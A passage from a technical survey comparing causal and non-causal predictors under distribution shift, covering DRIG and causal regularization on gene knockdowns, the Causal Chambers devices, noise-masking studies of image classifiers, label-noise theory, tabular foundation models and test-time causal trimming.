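Shen and colleagues trained DRIG, which penalises differences in risk between environments, on 11,485 undisturbed cells and a knockdown environment for each of the ten genes, with 100 to 500 cells each. They tested it on 50 other knockdowns, chosen from hundreds because least squares fitted to the undisturbed cells had the highest error on them. The worst error and the other plotted error quantiles fell as the penalty γ rose, then levelled off once γ passed about 5. Anchor regression also improved with γ, but its worst error stayed higher than DRIG's. Because anchor regression uses only differences in averages, Shen and colleagues infer that the knockdowns changed the variances as well as the averages.

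Berarducci and colleagues tested causal regularization on all 417 knockdown environments not used for training. With the full training data, least squares had lower error than causal regularization in 75.3% of these environments. With only 100 cells from each of the two training environments, it had lower error in 22.8%.

| | Shen and colleagues | Berarducci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed training cells | 11,485 | 11,485, or a sample of 100 |
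| Training knockdowns | All ten genes, as separate environments | Four covariate genes, pooled into one environment of 1,120 cells, or a sample of 100 |
| Test environments | The 50 where least squares did worst | All 417 that remained |
| Choice of γ | A range of fixed values | Cross-validation |
| Main measure | Worst error and other quantiles | Share of environments that each method wins |
| Better method | DRIG | Least squares with full data, causal regularization with 100 cells per environment |

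### Choosing test environments by the errors of least squares

The choice of test environments could produce much of this disagreement, as the three-variable system shows. Suppose noise of variance 0.5 enters X2 in 300 test environments, and noise of variance 8 enters it in another 100. Least squares has a risk of 0.625 in the first group and 2.5 in the second, while the causal predictor has a risk of 1 in both.

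Least squares therefore wins in 75% of the environments, but this count doesn't reflect the size of each win. Least squares loses by much more than it wins by, so the causal predictor has the lower average risk over all 400 environments, 1 against 1.09. If a researcher tests only on the 50 environments where least squares does worst, all 50 come from the noisy group and the causal predictor wins every time, but that result doesn't show how rare such environments are.

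The real results could fit together in the same way. When Berarducci and colleagues used the full data, least squares lost in about 103 of the 417 environments, and those losses could include 50 environments like the ones Shen and colleagues chose. The differences in error with full data were also mostly close to zero, with a longer tail on the side that favoured causal regularization.

Selecting environments by one method's errors also puts that method at a disadvantage. Even if two methods were equally good, each would by chance have larger errors in some environments, and the other would look better there. This can't easily explain the whole result here. Shen and colleagues selected the environments using least squares fitted to undisturbed cells, which is DRIG at γ = 0. They did not use least squares on all the training data, which is DRIG at γ = 1, for the selection, and the errors kept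 falling as γ rose above 1.

They selected these environments to find large shifts, but a high error does not always indicate a large shift. A knockdown that made the outcome gene more variable would raise the error of every predictor, even if the covariates had hardly shifted. Ranking the environments by how far their covariates had shifted would avoid this problem and not depend on any method's errors.

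Shen and colleagues also plotted the error against γ for several individual knockdowns. The error fell steadily for some, fell and then rose for others, and rose throughout for others. They interpret these patterns as strong, moderate and weak shifts, respectively. The patterns agree with the theory but are weak evidence for it, because the size of each shift is inferred from the error curve.

### Sample size and shift size

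Berarducci and colleagues attribute their full-data result to the small size of many shifts. They compared the second moments of each test environment with those of the training data. By this approximate classification, 121 environments were in the set that needs no extra protection, and another 77 were in the larger set that the chosen γ protects.

This can only be part of the explanation. Least squares won in about 314 environments. Even if these included all 121 of the nearest ones, it also won in at least 193 of the other 296, or about 65%. The classification may exaggerate how far away those environments are, because an environment counts as outside a set if it varies slightly too much in any single direction. The guarantee also concerns the worst case over a set, so a method can satisfy it and still lose in most of the environments in the set.

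The way they chose γ may have contributed. Their cross-validation picked the γ with the most stable risk between the two training environments, not the one with the lowest prediction error. This gave γ = 1.93 with full data and 0.28 with 100 cells per environment. DRIG uses a different scale. With two equally weighted environments, one of which varies more in every direction, causal regularization with penalty γ gives the same weights as DRIG with penalty γ + 1. The selected values would then be about 2.9 and 1.3 on DRIG's scale, both below 5, where the gains in the other study flattened out.

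The two studies also trained on different knockdowns. Shen and colleagues included cells in which the outcome gene was knocked down, so DRIG could learn from shifts in the outcome itself. Berarducci and colleagues used only knockdowns of covariate genes, so their method had less relevant variation to learn from if many of the test knockdowns affect the outcome directly.

The reversal with small samples is due more to estimation error than to the shifts, since the test environments stayed the same. By a standard approximation, estimating nine coefficients from 200 cells adds about 4.5% (9/200) to the risk of least squares, compared with well under 1% for thousands of cells. Most of the differences between the two methods were small, so an extra few per cent could change the result of many of the 417 comparisons.

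Berarducci and colleagues suggest that mild regularization helps by adding information about how the training environments differ, but they compared it only with least squares. Ridge regression also stabilizes weights estimated from few cells, so without comparing against it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the knockdowns. Causal regularization still had its clearest advantage where a method designed for robustness should help, in environments with extreme errors, including some outside the protected set.

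The 417 results are also not fully independent, because they all compare the same two fitted predictors. If the sampled cells happened to give least squares a poor weight on one gene, least squares could predict slightly worse than the other predictor in hundreds of similar environments. The 22.8% figure appears to come from a single draw of cells, and another draw might give a very different result.

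### A nonlinear version

Both of these analyses use linear predictors. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) extends DRIG to nonlinear relationships. The method first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the covariates into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct them from those numbers, and then applies DRIG to the compressed numbers. The theory assumes that some transformation of the covariates makes the causal system linear, and that the autoencoder finds this transformation up to a linear change of coordinates.

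Sola and colleagues used the same undisturbed cells and ten training knockdowns as the original DRIG study, and tested on knockdowns of unrecorded genes. Their method generally had lower errors than a neural network with standard training. It also did better than a network trained by invariant risk minimization, a method for finding a representation whose best predictor is the same in every training environment. The advantage was larger at high γ and levelled off above about γ = 10. They did not compare their method with linear DRIG, so the experiment doesn't show whether the nonlinear step improved on it.

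In their simulations, invariant risk minimization did worse than standard training. They suggest this may be because the simulated shifts were limited in size, while the method is designed to protect against shifts of any size.

### Using a few labelled cells

A researcher who can measure the outcome in some cells from a new environment no longer has to prepare for the worst case. Shen and colleagues drew small labelled samples from their 50 pooled test environments and used them to adjust DRIG's penalties, so that the set of shifts it protected against matched the new data more closely. With relatively few labelled cells, the adjusted versions had lower errors than every method that used only the training data. The more flexible version also beat least squares fitted to the labelled test cells alone, although its lead shrank as the number of labelled cells grew.

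The number of labels needed depends on the size of the shift. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* In their example, the outcome has two causes and two effects, and every noise term has variance 1. A shift of size t is added to both causes and one effect, but the other effect's equation stays the same. The risks in the new environment are

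- 1/3 + t²/9 for least squares on all four covariates
- 1/2 for least squares on the two causes and the undisturbed effect
- 1 for the causal predictor.

Least squares on all the variables is the most accurate of the three predictors until t² reaches 1.5, and it beats the causal predictor until t² reaches 6. Above 1.5, the most accurate predictor still uses an effect of the outcome, because the shift did not change that effect's equation.

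Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labelled cases needed to choose reliably between two predictors is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in their risks. Their method also needs a minimum number of cases, which grows with the number of covariates. The first two predictors differ in risk by 0.007 at t = 1.2 and by 0.83, or 125 times as much, at t = 3. Apart from that minimum, choosing between them therefore takes about 125 times fewer cases at t = 3.

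If the same holds for the gene data, a few labelled cells would be enough to find the better method in environments where the methods differ greatly. Finding it would take far more cells in the many environments where the methods nearly tie, but a wrong choice there would reduce accuracy only slightly.

### A machine with a known causal graph

Nobody can check a causal predictor of gene activity against the full causal graph. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) therefore built two computer-controlled devices, described in *The Causal Chambers*, whose physics is simple enough to work out. One is a wind tunnel with fans, a hatch and barometers. The other is a light tunnel, in which a lamp with red, green and blue settings shines through two rotating polarizers. Sensors before, between and after the polarizers record infrared and visible light.

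The light tunnel has 41 variables apart from its camera images, and the computer can set 32 of them directly. Gamella and colleagues derived its causal graph from physics and checked it with randomised experiments. An arrow from one variable to another means an intervention on the first changes later measurements of the second. A missing arrow is less certain, because the experiments may have had too little data to detect a weak effect.

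To test prediction, they fitted linear regressions of the first sensor's infrared reading on different sets of covariates, using 100 observations. They then measured the average absolute error on 1,000 observations from each of several interventions. The regression on the three lamp settings, which are causes of the reading, had the most stable error. Regressions that included other sensors' readings did better under the training conditions but worse when an intervention changed those readings directly or indirectly, for example through a different exposure time.

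When a visible-light reading serves only as a covariate, a new exposure time changes the measurement. It rescales the reading instead of adding random noise, so the law for measurement noise doesn't give the size of the loss. The result still goes in the direction the theory predicts, and here the researchers knew both the causes and the target of each intervention.

The extra sensors probably helped in training because they were proxies for causes that the "causal" regression left out. That regression uses the main lamp's settings, but two small lamps beside each sensor also affect both its infrared and its visible reading. If the small lamps' brightness varied, the visible reading carried information about it that the regression lacked.

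In one wind tunnel experiment, Gamella and colleagues trained a neural network on 4,000 pressure curves to predict the position of the hatch, and so a cause from its effect. They then raised the number of readings behind each pressure value from four to eight, which should make the curve less noisy. This small change was enough to make the network fail, presumably because it had fitted details of the old signal, including its noise. A linear predictor would not have failed this way, since removing independent noise from a covariate can't raise a linear predictor's risk.

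Berarducci and colleagues used the light tunnel to test how well causal regularization identifies causes. The outcome was the infrared reading at the second sensor, and five of the 17 covariates are its direct causes. They trained on each of the 1,378 possible pairs of 53 intervention environments, with 1,000 observations per environment. Cross-validation chose a penalty of zero for 521 pairs, which made the method identical to least squares.

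In the other 857 pairs, least squares picked out an average of 3.23 of the five causes and causal regularization 3.19. Causal regularization correctly left out 68.1% of the 12 non-causes, compared with 64.1% for least squares, so false alarms fell from about 4.3 to 3.8 per pair. Berarducci and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹² for this improvement, but their test treats the pairs as independent. Each environment can appear in up to 52 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the pairs were independent.

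This experiment does not measure prediction error, and it would be a poor setting for comparing causal and non-causal predictors. All five direct causes of the second sensor's reading are recorded, and none of the covariates is an effect of it. Given those causes, the other covariates add little information, so least squares with enough data and a suitable functional form should be close to the causal predictor.

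*The Causal Chambers* also warns that success in such a small system may not carry over to larger ones. The machine has to be simple enough for its causal graph to be reliable. The gene data come from a far more complicated system, but the predictors use only ten of its variables.

### Error against the strength of an intervention

None of these experiments traces a full curve of error against perturbation size. In the gene data, each test environment is a single knockdown, so nobody can compare the same intervention at several strengths. The light tunnel could supply such a curve, because its lamps have 256 brightness levels and its polarizers turn in steps of 0.1 degrees, but Gamella and colleagues organise their comparison by which variable changed rather than by how much. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the light tunnel to predict the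 green lamp's setting, a cause of the sensor readings, but has only one test environment.

The graded comparisons come from simulations in which Shen and colleagues generated data from random linear systems with ten covariates. The training interventions had a strength of 10, and the test interventions ranged from 1 to 100. The best value of γ rose steadily with the strength of the test interventions. When the interventions affected only the covariates, the causal coefficients had the same error at every strength. In a related simulation, they were too conservative for weak and moderate interventions. When the interventions also affected the outcome and the hidden variables, as knockdowns of unrecorded genes may do, the causal coefficients performed much worse than the other methods.

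## Experiments with noise added to the inputs of neural networks

When a network classifies photographs, its covariates are pixels, and a researcher can add noise of any strength to any part of the picture. To test directly whether the network relies on non-causal correlations, the researcher can add the same noise to the object alone and to its surroundings alone, then compare how much accuracy falls in each case. If a network recognises ducks partly by the water around them, noise on the water should reduce its accuracy on ducks.

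The pixels in a photo of a duck do not cause the label "duck", just as a handwritten 7 does not cause the writer's intention to write a 7. Researchers in this field therefore distinguish "core" features, which belong to the object, from "spurious" features, which only tend to appear with it. They use core features as a substitute for causes because the link between core features and the label should hold when the scene changes.

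Pixel noise is measurement noise because it alters the image without changing the duck or the water in the scene. Even a network that used only core features would lose accuracy when noise covered the object. The evidence that a network relies on non-causal features is therefore the accuracy it loses when noise is added to the surroundings.

### How Salient ImageNet located the two regions

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Nobody had marked which parts of each photograph were core, and doing so by hand would have been very expensive. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, used the neurons of a trained network to do most of the work:

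1. They took a network trained to resist small adversarial changes, because single neurons near the output of such a network often respond to things that people can recognise, such as a beak or a branch.
2. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five neurons that contributed most to the prediction, measured by average activation times weight.
3. Five workers looked at the images that activated each neuron most, with the active region highlighted, and judged whether that region was part of the object. If most of them chose the background or a separate object, the feature counted as spurious.
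4. For each neuron, the 65 training images of the class with the highest activations joined the dataset, and the neuron's activation map on each image became a mask for the feature.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five features were spurious. The method can only find features that occupy a region of the image.

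A mask gives each pixel a value m between 0 and 1. Singla and Feizi added normal noise with standard deviation σm to each pixel, so the noise was strongest where the neuron was most active and weaker elsewhere. They preferred noise to black patches because the networks had never seen black patches in training, and accuracy might have fallen just because the patches were unfamiliar.

The drake is the clearest example. A standard network recognised 95.4% of the drakes in the original images. Noise at σ = 0.25 leaves the content of the picture visible. At that level, noise on any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any one core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

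In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is easy to meet because the comparison can be between the most damaging spurious region and the least damaging core region.

Singla and Feizi also raised the noise step by step. Without noise, accuracy was 100% for both triumphal arches and ostriches. With noise of σ = 2 on the spurious regions, it fell to about 40% for the arches and almost zero for the ostriches.

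At every noise level, noise on core regions reduced the class-averaged accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise on spurious regions did. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks did not distinguish between the two kinds of region.

### Better masks and a fairer score

That conclusion may depend partly on the masks. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends the dataset to all 1,000 classes and notes that the original comparison used different images for the two kinds of noise. The core and spurious masks could also overlap, so noise meant for the background sometimes covered the object. The newer study uses the same images for both tests, slightly enlarges the core mask, and treats everything outside it as background.

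It also corrects for general resistance to noise. A network that tolerates noise everywhere will show only a small gap between the two tests, even if it relies heavily on the background. Let A be accuracy with a noisy background, B accuracy with a noisy object, and M the average of the two. The relative core sensitivity is

(A − B) / (2 × the smaller of M and 1 − M).

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. For example, a network with 52% accuracy on noisy backgrounds and 12% on noisy objects averages 32%. Its gap is 40 points out of a possible 64, so it scores about 0.62. A negative score would mean that background noise reduced accuracy more than object noise did.

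The study covered 42 networks, including convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of an image, and transformers, which can combine information from all of its patches. At σ = 0.25, the average score was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Both averages are positive, so noise on the object did more harm on average than noise on the background, unlike in the original comparison.

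A single network's accuracy on clean images poorly predicted its accuracy on images with noisy backgrounds. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differed by 0.37 points on clean images and by 9.23 points when the background was noisy.

### Seven strengths of noise

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) paid people to outline the objects instead of using neuron-based masks. Their dataset has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as birds, ships and trucks. They added noise to the object or the background at seven strengths, from σ = 30/255 to 210/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, with ten random draws at each strength.

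All the networks had over 90% accuracy on clean images. On average, they were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background, but this varied greatly by class. Many networks lost more accuracy from noise around a ship than from noise on the ship, and maps of the pixels that influenced the prediction often highlighted water and coast. Adversarial training, which is meant to make networks more robust, made convolutional networks more sensitive to the background relative to the object.

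As the noise grew, the sensitivity score stayed roughly level for convolutional networks and rose for transformers. This may explain why transformers looked worse in the larger study, which used a single noise level close to the second-lowest of the seven tested here. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention away from a corrupted region.

But the score can also change when the classifier stays the same. For a linear classifier whose margin has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, with weights of 1 on the object and 1/2 on the background, the accuracy formula for noisy margins gives the following.

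| Noise variance | Accuracy, noise on object | Accuracy, noise on background | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.2% | 97.6% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 92.1% | 96.3% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 0.42 |
| 15 | 69.1% | 82.1% | 0.26 |
| 99 | 57.9% | 65.3% | 0.10 |

The score rises and then falls even though the weights are the same in every row. Transformers were more resistant to noise overall, so their scores may still have been rising while those of the convolutional networks were near the peak. Images with the background painted grey provide better evidence for the explanation Moayeri and colleagues favour. Transformers performed well on these images, and when the researchers refitted the final layer on them, only the transformers' features still supported accurate classification.

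### Training with noisy backgrounds

Adding noise to the background during training might remove the weakness that such noise exposes. *Core Risk Minimization* tested this with a convolutional network, adding noise outside the core mask in randomly chosen batches of training images. A second version of the training method also penalised the network when small changes to the background would have changed its loss.

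| Training | Clean images | Noisy background | Noisy object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Background noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Background noise and penalty | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

The combined method raised accuracy by almost 12 points on noisy backgrounds without lowering it on clean images. But in the three-variable system, tuning the weights to noise on X2 always lowered accuracy in the undisturbed environment. That calculation assumed unlimited data. A real network can learn accidental features of its training set, and reducing its reliance on them may improve accuracy on clean images too.

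The test noise was the same kind as the training noise, so the gain doesn't show that the network would recognise a drake on a lawn. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) instead collects real photographs that contain the spurious feature but not the object, and checks whether a classifier still predicts the object. Every network trained on the standard ImageNet classes alone was heavily influenced by such features. This kind of test needs no masks or artificial noise, but it provides no way to adjust the size of the perturbation.

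### Corrupting the whole image

Most robustness tests corrupt the entire image. They are usually modeled on ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Recent versions of these tests evaluate vision-language models, which match images with text or answer questions about images.

*SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. CLIP's accuracy fell visibly starting at level 3 for Gaussian noise and level 4 for shot noise, which imitates random variation in the light reaching a sensor. The benchmark leaves out level 5 because the object is often no longer visible, so a model that used only core features would fail there too.

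Newer models often stay accurate under milder corruption. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions, and suggests that their huge training sets contain plenty of blurred and noisy pictures. If so, training has already adjusted the models' weights to part of the test noise.

The choice of questions can hide or exaggerate a loss of accuracy. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that broad benchmarks can contain many questions that models answer almost the same way under any corruption. It selects more sensitive questions and tests 13 models on 19 corruptions at five severities, recording whether a changed answer persists as the corruption gets worse. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) observes that designers of such benchmarks often assume that more distorted images are harder, and describes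 current models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile".

*GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 open models on the same questions about clean and corrupted videos. Of the 12 corruptions, obstructions on the glass in front of the camera reduced every model's accuracy the most. Accuracy usually fell most on the most basic questions and always fell least on third-level questions, where it started lower and had less room to fall.

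None of these drops in accuracy shows by itself that a model relied on the background. Consider two linear classifiers, each with a mean margin of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The first has weights of 0.8 on the object and 0.6 on the background, and the second has weights of 0.6 on the object and 0.8 on the background. Adding noise of variance 15 to both the object and the background lowers the accuracy of both classifiers to 69.1%, because their squared weights have the same sum. Adding the same noise to the background alone lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 78.5% and the second's to 73.0%.

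A test that adds noise to the whole image can even favour the model that relies on non-causal correlations. In the three-variable system, measurement noise on both covariates raises the causal predictor's risk twice as fast as that of least squares. A researcher who saw only those two curves might wrongly conclude that the causal predictor was the one relying on a non-causal correlation.

Whole-image tests measure the damage from a particular fault, such as a dirty lens, which matters to anyone who has to use the camera. Finding the reason for the damage takes a separate measurement. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes evaluations that report a single overall score without separating evidence from the object and cues from the background.

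*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) measures errors due to the background separately, and finds that unusual viewpoints lower CLIP's accuracy without increasing those errors. It also finds that the errors remain common even in large models, and that models that divide the picture into smaller patches rely less on the background. Moayeri and colleagues had found the same effect of patch size using noise, when they compared transformers with patches 16 and 32 pixels wide.

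### Noisy labels and nuisance features

Noise in the training labels can also affect how a model responds to later changes in its inputs. *Accuracy on the Line* describes how, across many datasets, models that are more accurate in the training environment also tend to be more accurate in other environments. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how wrong labels can reverse this pattern.

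The loss of accuracy comes from memorisation. Suppose a training photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". Nothing about the cat supports that label, so a model that must fit every training label has to use some irrelevant detail of the photograph, which Sanyal and colleagues call a nuisance feature. A large model can memorise thousands of wrong labels this way and still do well on new data from the same environment, where these details are mostly harmless. If the nuisance features shift, the weights on them start to reduce the model's accuracy.

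Their lower bound applies to a linear classifier that gives weight to K nuisance features. It requires three conditions:

- Each of those K weights has a size between τ and M.
- The average shift pushes against the weights. Averaged over the K features in proportion to their weights, the push in the harmful direction is at least γ.
- No positive score in the training environment exceeds Kτγ, so no case is too secure for the shift to overturn.

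The shift must leave the informative features alone and be independent across the nuisance features, with a spread of at most s (for normal noise, its standard deviation). If C is the largest positive score, the chance that the shift overturns any given positive prediction is at least

1 − exp(−K(τγ − C/K)² / (2s²M²)).

Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, the average push is 0.25, the spread is 0.5 and the largest score is 1. The shift then overturns at least 22% of positive predictions with 50 nuisance features and at least 99% with 100. Each feature moves only slightly, but the average movements all push the score in the same direction, while the random variations largely cancel out.

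A related result relaxes the third condition and bounds the error by the share of cases with small margins. Another shows that when a model uses the smallest weights that fit a noisy training set exactly, certain kinds of label noise force at least one nuisance weight to be large.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on satellite images in which the region of the world matched the label 90% of the time in training. They fitted more than 400 networks and tested them on images from a later period. Without label noise, the networks that did better in the training environment also did better in the test. When the label noise probability was 0.5 and the networks fitted every training label, this relation became negative. Among networks that did not perfectly fit the noisy labels, it was weaker but still positive. The relation also reversed on coloured handwritten digits as label noise increased.

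The reversal occurred with a high level of label noise, one half, and needed a complete fit to the training data, so these experiments do not show that the usual pattern fails in ordinary datasets. A spurious correlation alone was not enough to reverse the pattern, since the satellite images had the same correlation with and without label noise.

In a simulation with one informative covariate and 299 nuisance covariates, 20% of the labels were made wrong. A larger training set then raised accuracy in the training environment but lowered it after the shift. With clean labels, accuracy rose in both settings. A larger noisy dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise, and the fitted model used more nuisance covariates and gave them larger weights.

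The shift in this simulation was severe, however. Sanyal and colleagues moved each nuisance covariate by an average of 0.25 against the sign of its fitted weight, so the shift was chosen to harm each model's predictions. Models that used more nuisance covariates also received a larger total shift, which accounts for some of the loss from extra data. As the researchers made the shift closer to perpendicular to the weights, the positive relation gradually returned.

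Sanyal and colleagues leave open which kinds of label noise and which training algorithms make the problem worse. Methods that limit memorisation might reduce it, and the results from networks whose training was stopped early give some support for this.

### Models that learn a table from examples

Pretrained table networks, like those that Nguyen and colleagues monitored, infer how inputs relate to labels from labelled rows, called the context, that the user supplies with the rows to predict. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined three of these networks and found that different methods can produce similar accuracy. TabPFNv2 and Mitra behave roughly as if they took a vote among the labels of similar context rows. TabICLv2 behaves as if it compared each new row with an average for each class.

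Biloš and colleagues used these descriptions to design eight changes to the context to try to make the models fail. They tested the changes on 24 classification datasets, on which the models had accuracies of about 88% without the changes. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Change | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding with noise | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
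| Flipped labels on the most central rows | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| False labels near class centres | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| False labels near class boundaries | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Cubic rescaling of values | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Softened exponential rescaling | −2.2 | −2.3 | −2.5 |
| Values replaced by their ranks | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 |
| Reweighted high- and low-variance directions | −8.3 | −5.0 | −8.9 |

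Replacing values with ranks keeps their order but discards the distances between them. This greatly reduced the accuracy of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 but barely affected Mitra, which already converts values to quantiles. To identify which losses were due to the models, Biloš and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network on the same altered rows, and it lost much less accuracy than TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 from the ranks and the flipped central labels. Noise padding and reweighted directions reduced its accuracy at least as much as that of the pretrained models, so those losses seem to come from the damaged data.

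This comparison does not separate causal from non-causal columns, and it gives one figure for each change rather than a curve. It also concerns the context, where noise has a very different effect than it does in the rows to predict. To see the difference in the three-variable system, suppose a model infers the best linear weights from a large context, and noise of variance v enters X2, the effect of the outcome.

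| Where the noise enters | Risk at v = 0 | v = 4 | v = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows to predict only | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Context only | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Noise in the context moves the model's weights towards the causal ones, so the model's risk never exceeds 1, the risk of the causal predictor. If the noise appears only in the rows to predict, the context contains no information about it, and the model does no better than ordinary least squares. A model that learns from its context could therefore adapt to a noisier instrument if the user supplied a few labelled rows from that instrument. An experiment could test how closely the real models follow these curves. It would be simple to run, because the experimenter can generate tables with known causes and choose which column to add noise to.

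### Removing non-causal directions at test time

Labelled examples from the new environment are often unavailable. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces TACT, a method meant to remove non-causal information from a trained network using only the unlabelled test inputs. TACT works on the network's representation, the list of numbers that its last layer compares with a template for each class.

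TACT makes many altered copies of each test input. The alterations should change only non-causal content, such as the staining colours in a tissue slide. The network computes a representation of each copy, and principal component analysis finds the directions in which these representations vary most. TACT treats those directions as non-causal and removes them from the input's representation and from the class templates. It then averages the trimmed templates over the test batches seen so far and predicts the class whose template best matches the representation.

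Liu and colleagues tested TACT on recordings of birdsong, tissue slides that may show tumours, online comments that may be toxic, artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and newer ImageNet-style photographs. They also retrained the network during testing, using TACT's predictions as labels.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Best rival | TACT | TACT with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsong | 22.7 | 27.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
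| Tissue slides | 62.3 | 83.0 | 70.2 | 83.7 |
| Comments | 55.4 | 56.6 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Renditions | 41.8 | 48.8 | 43.6 | 48.8 |
| Newer photographs | 63.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.4 |

The figures are percentages. They show the F1 score for birdsong, accuracy in the lowest-scoring group for comments, and overall accuracy for the rest. The gain was largest for the comments, where the researchers knew most about the problem. Toxicity in the training comments was correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups, so the researchers made the altered copies by adding harmless sentences that mention such groups. Trimming gained less than half a percentage point for the newer photographs, where nobody knew what had shifted.

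These gains are also somewhat optimistic, because Liu and colleagues chose the settings of every method, including the number of directions TACT removes, by performance on the test data. This is fair to the other methods, but someone without test labels could not choose settings this way.

Trimming corrects a mistake when the removed part of the representation lowers the margin for the correct class by more than the rest raises it. For example, if the removed part contributes −3 to the margin and the rest contributes +2, the prediction is wrong before trimming and right afterwards. If the removed part contributes +3 and the rest contributes −1, trimming turns a right answer into a wrong one.

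The second case can arise when the altered copies change something causal. For example, random colour changes might hide the redness that helps to identify a strawberry. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* reports that colour changes alone lowered accuracy on the newer photographs from 63.0% to 61.9%. On the tissue slides, general-purpose image changes raised accuracy to as much as 79.7%, but only when the method kept the first direction and removed later ones. Removing only the first direction made the predictions worse, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this direction held important causal information.

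Trimming can remove useful signal even when the copies are perfect. Principal component analysis finds directions at right angles, but a network doesn't have to store causal and non-causal features that way. Trimming both the representation and the template removes a quarter of a causal feature's contribution to the score if the feature lies at 60 degrees to the removed direction, and three quarters if it lies at 30 degrees.

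*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) gives some support to the idea of subtraction. It finds that vision-language models represent a picture approximately as the sum of a part for the object and a part for the background. The two parts can still point in similar directions, so the finding doesn't rule out this kind of loss.

Even when only a non-causal feature is removed, accuracy falls if that feature still predicts the outcome. TACT removes the chosen directions completely, however little they have shifted, much as the causal predictor ignores X2 even when the noise is well below the crossover point. All five datasets contain a shift, so the reported gains don't measure how much accuracy TACT would lose in an environment like the training one.

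## Comparisons across real populations: do causal features transfer better?

When a model moves to another hospital or state, the people, the measurements and the causes of the outcome can all change at once, whereas a researcher who adds noise to a photograph knows what changed and by how much. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models that use only causes transfer better. Across 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they found none where using only the causes gave higher accuracy in a new environment.

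Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt published in 2023 to study natural shifts in tabular data. According to Nastl and Hardt, the TableShift study found no specialised training method that systematically beat standard training, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the same for images in 2020. Both studies compared training methods, whereas Nastl and Hardt changed the covariates that the models received.

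### Sorting covariates into causes and effects

Nobody knows the full causal graph behind a health survey, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the covariates by hand, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They labelled a covariate "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A larger set, "arguably causal", adds covariates that plausibly affect the outcome, including some that the outcome may also affect. "Anti-causal" covariates are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

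In the diabetes task, the environments are groups defined by race. The causal set consists of sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

| Task | All covariates | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
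| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | None |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | None |

In 11 of the 16 tasks, Nastl and Hardt identified no covariates caused by the outcome, so most tasks have no known counterpart to X2 in the three-variable system. For sepsis, the full set has only one more covariate than the arguably causal set. Comparing the full set with the causal set in such a task mostly measures how much accuracy is lost by leaving out probable causes.

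The models that used only causes were also not strictly causal predictors, because they learned whichever weights predicted best, and a hidden confounder could distort those weights.

For each set of covariates, Nastl and Hardt trained decision-tree ensembles, several kinds of neural network and models designed for robustness. In the eight tasks with enough training environments, they added methods that learn from differences between environments, including causal ones such as invariant risk minimization. They tried 50 settings of each method and chose among them by accuracy in the training environments. The main comparison used about 42,000 trained models.

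### Accuracy in old and new environments

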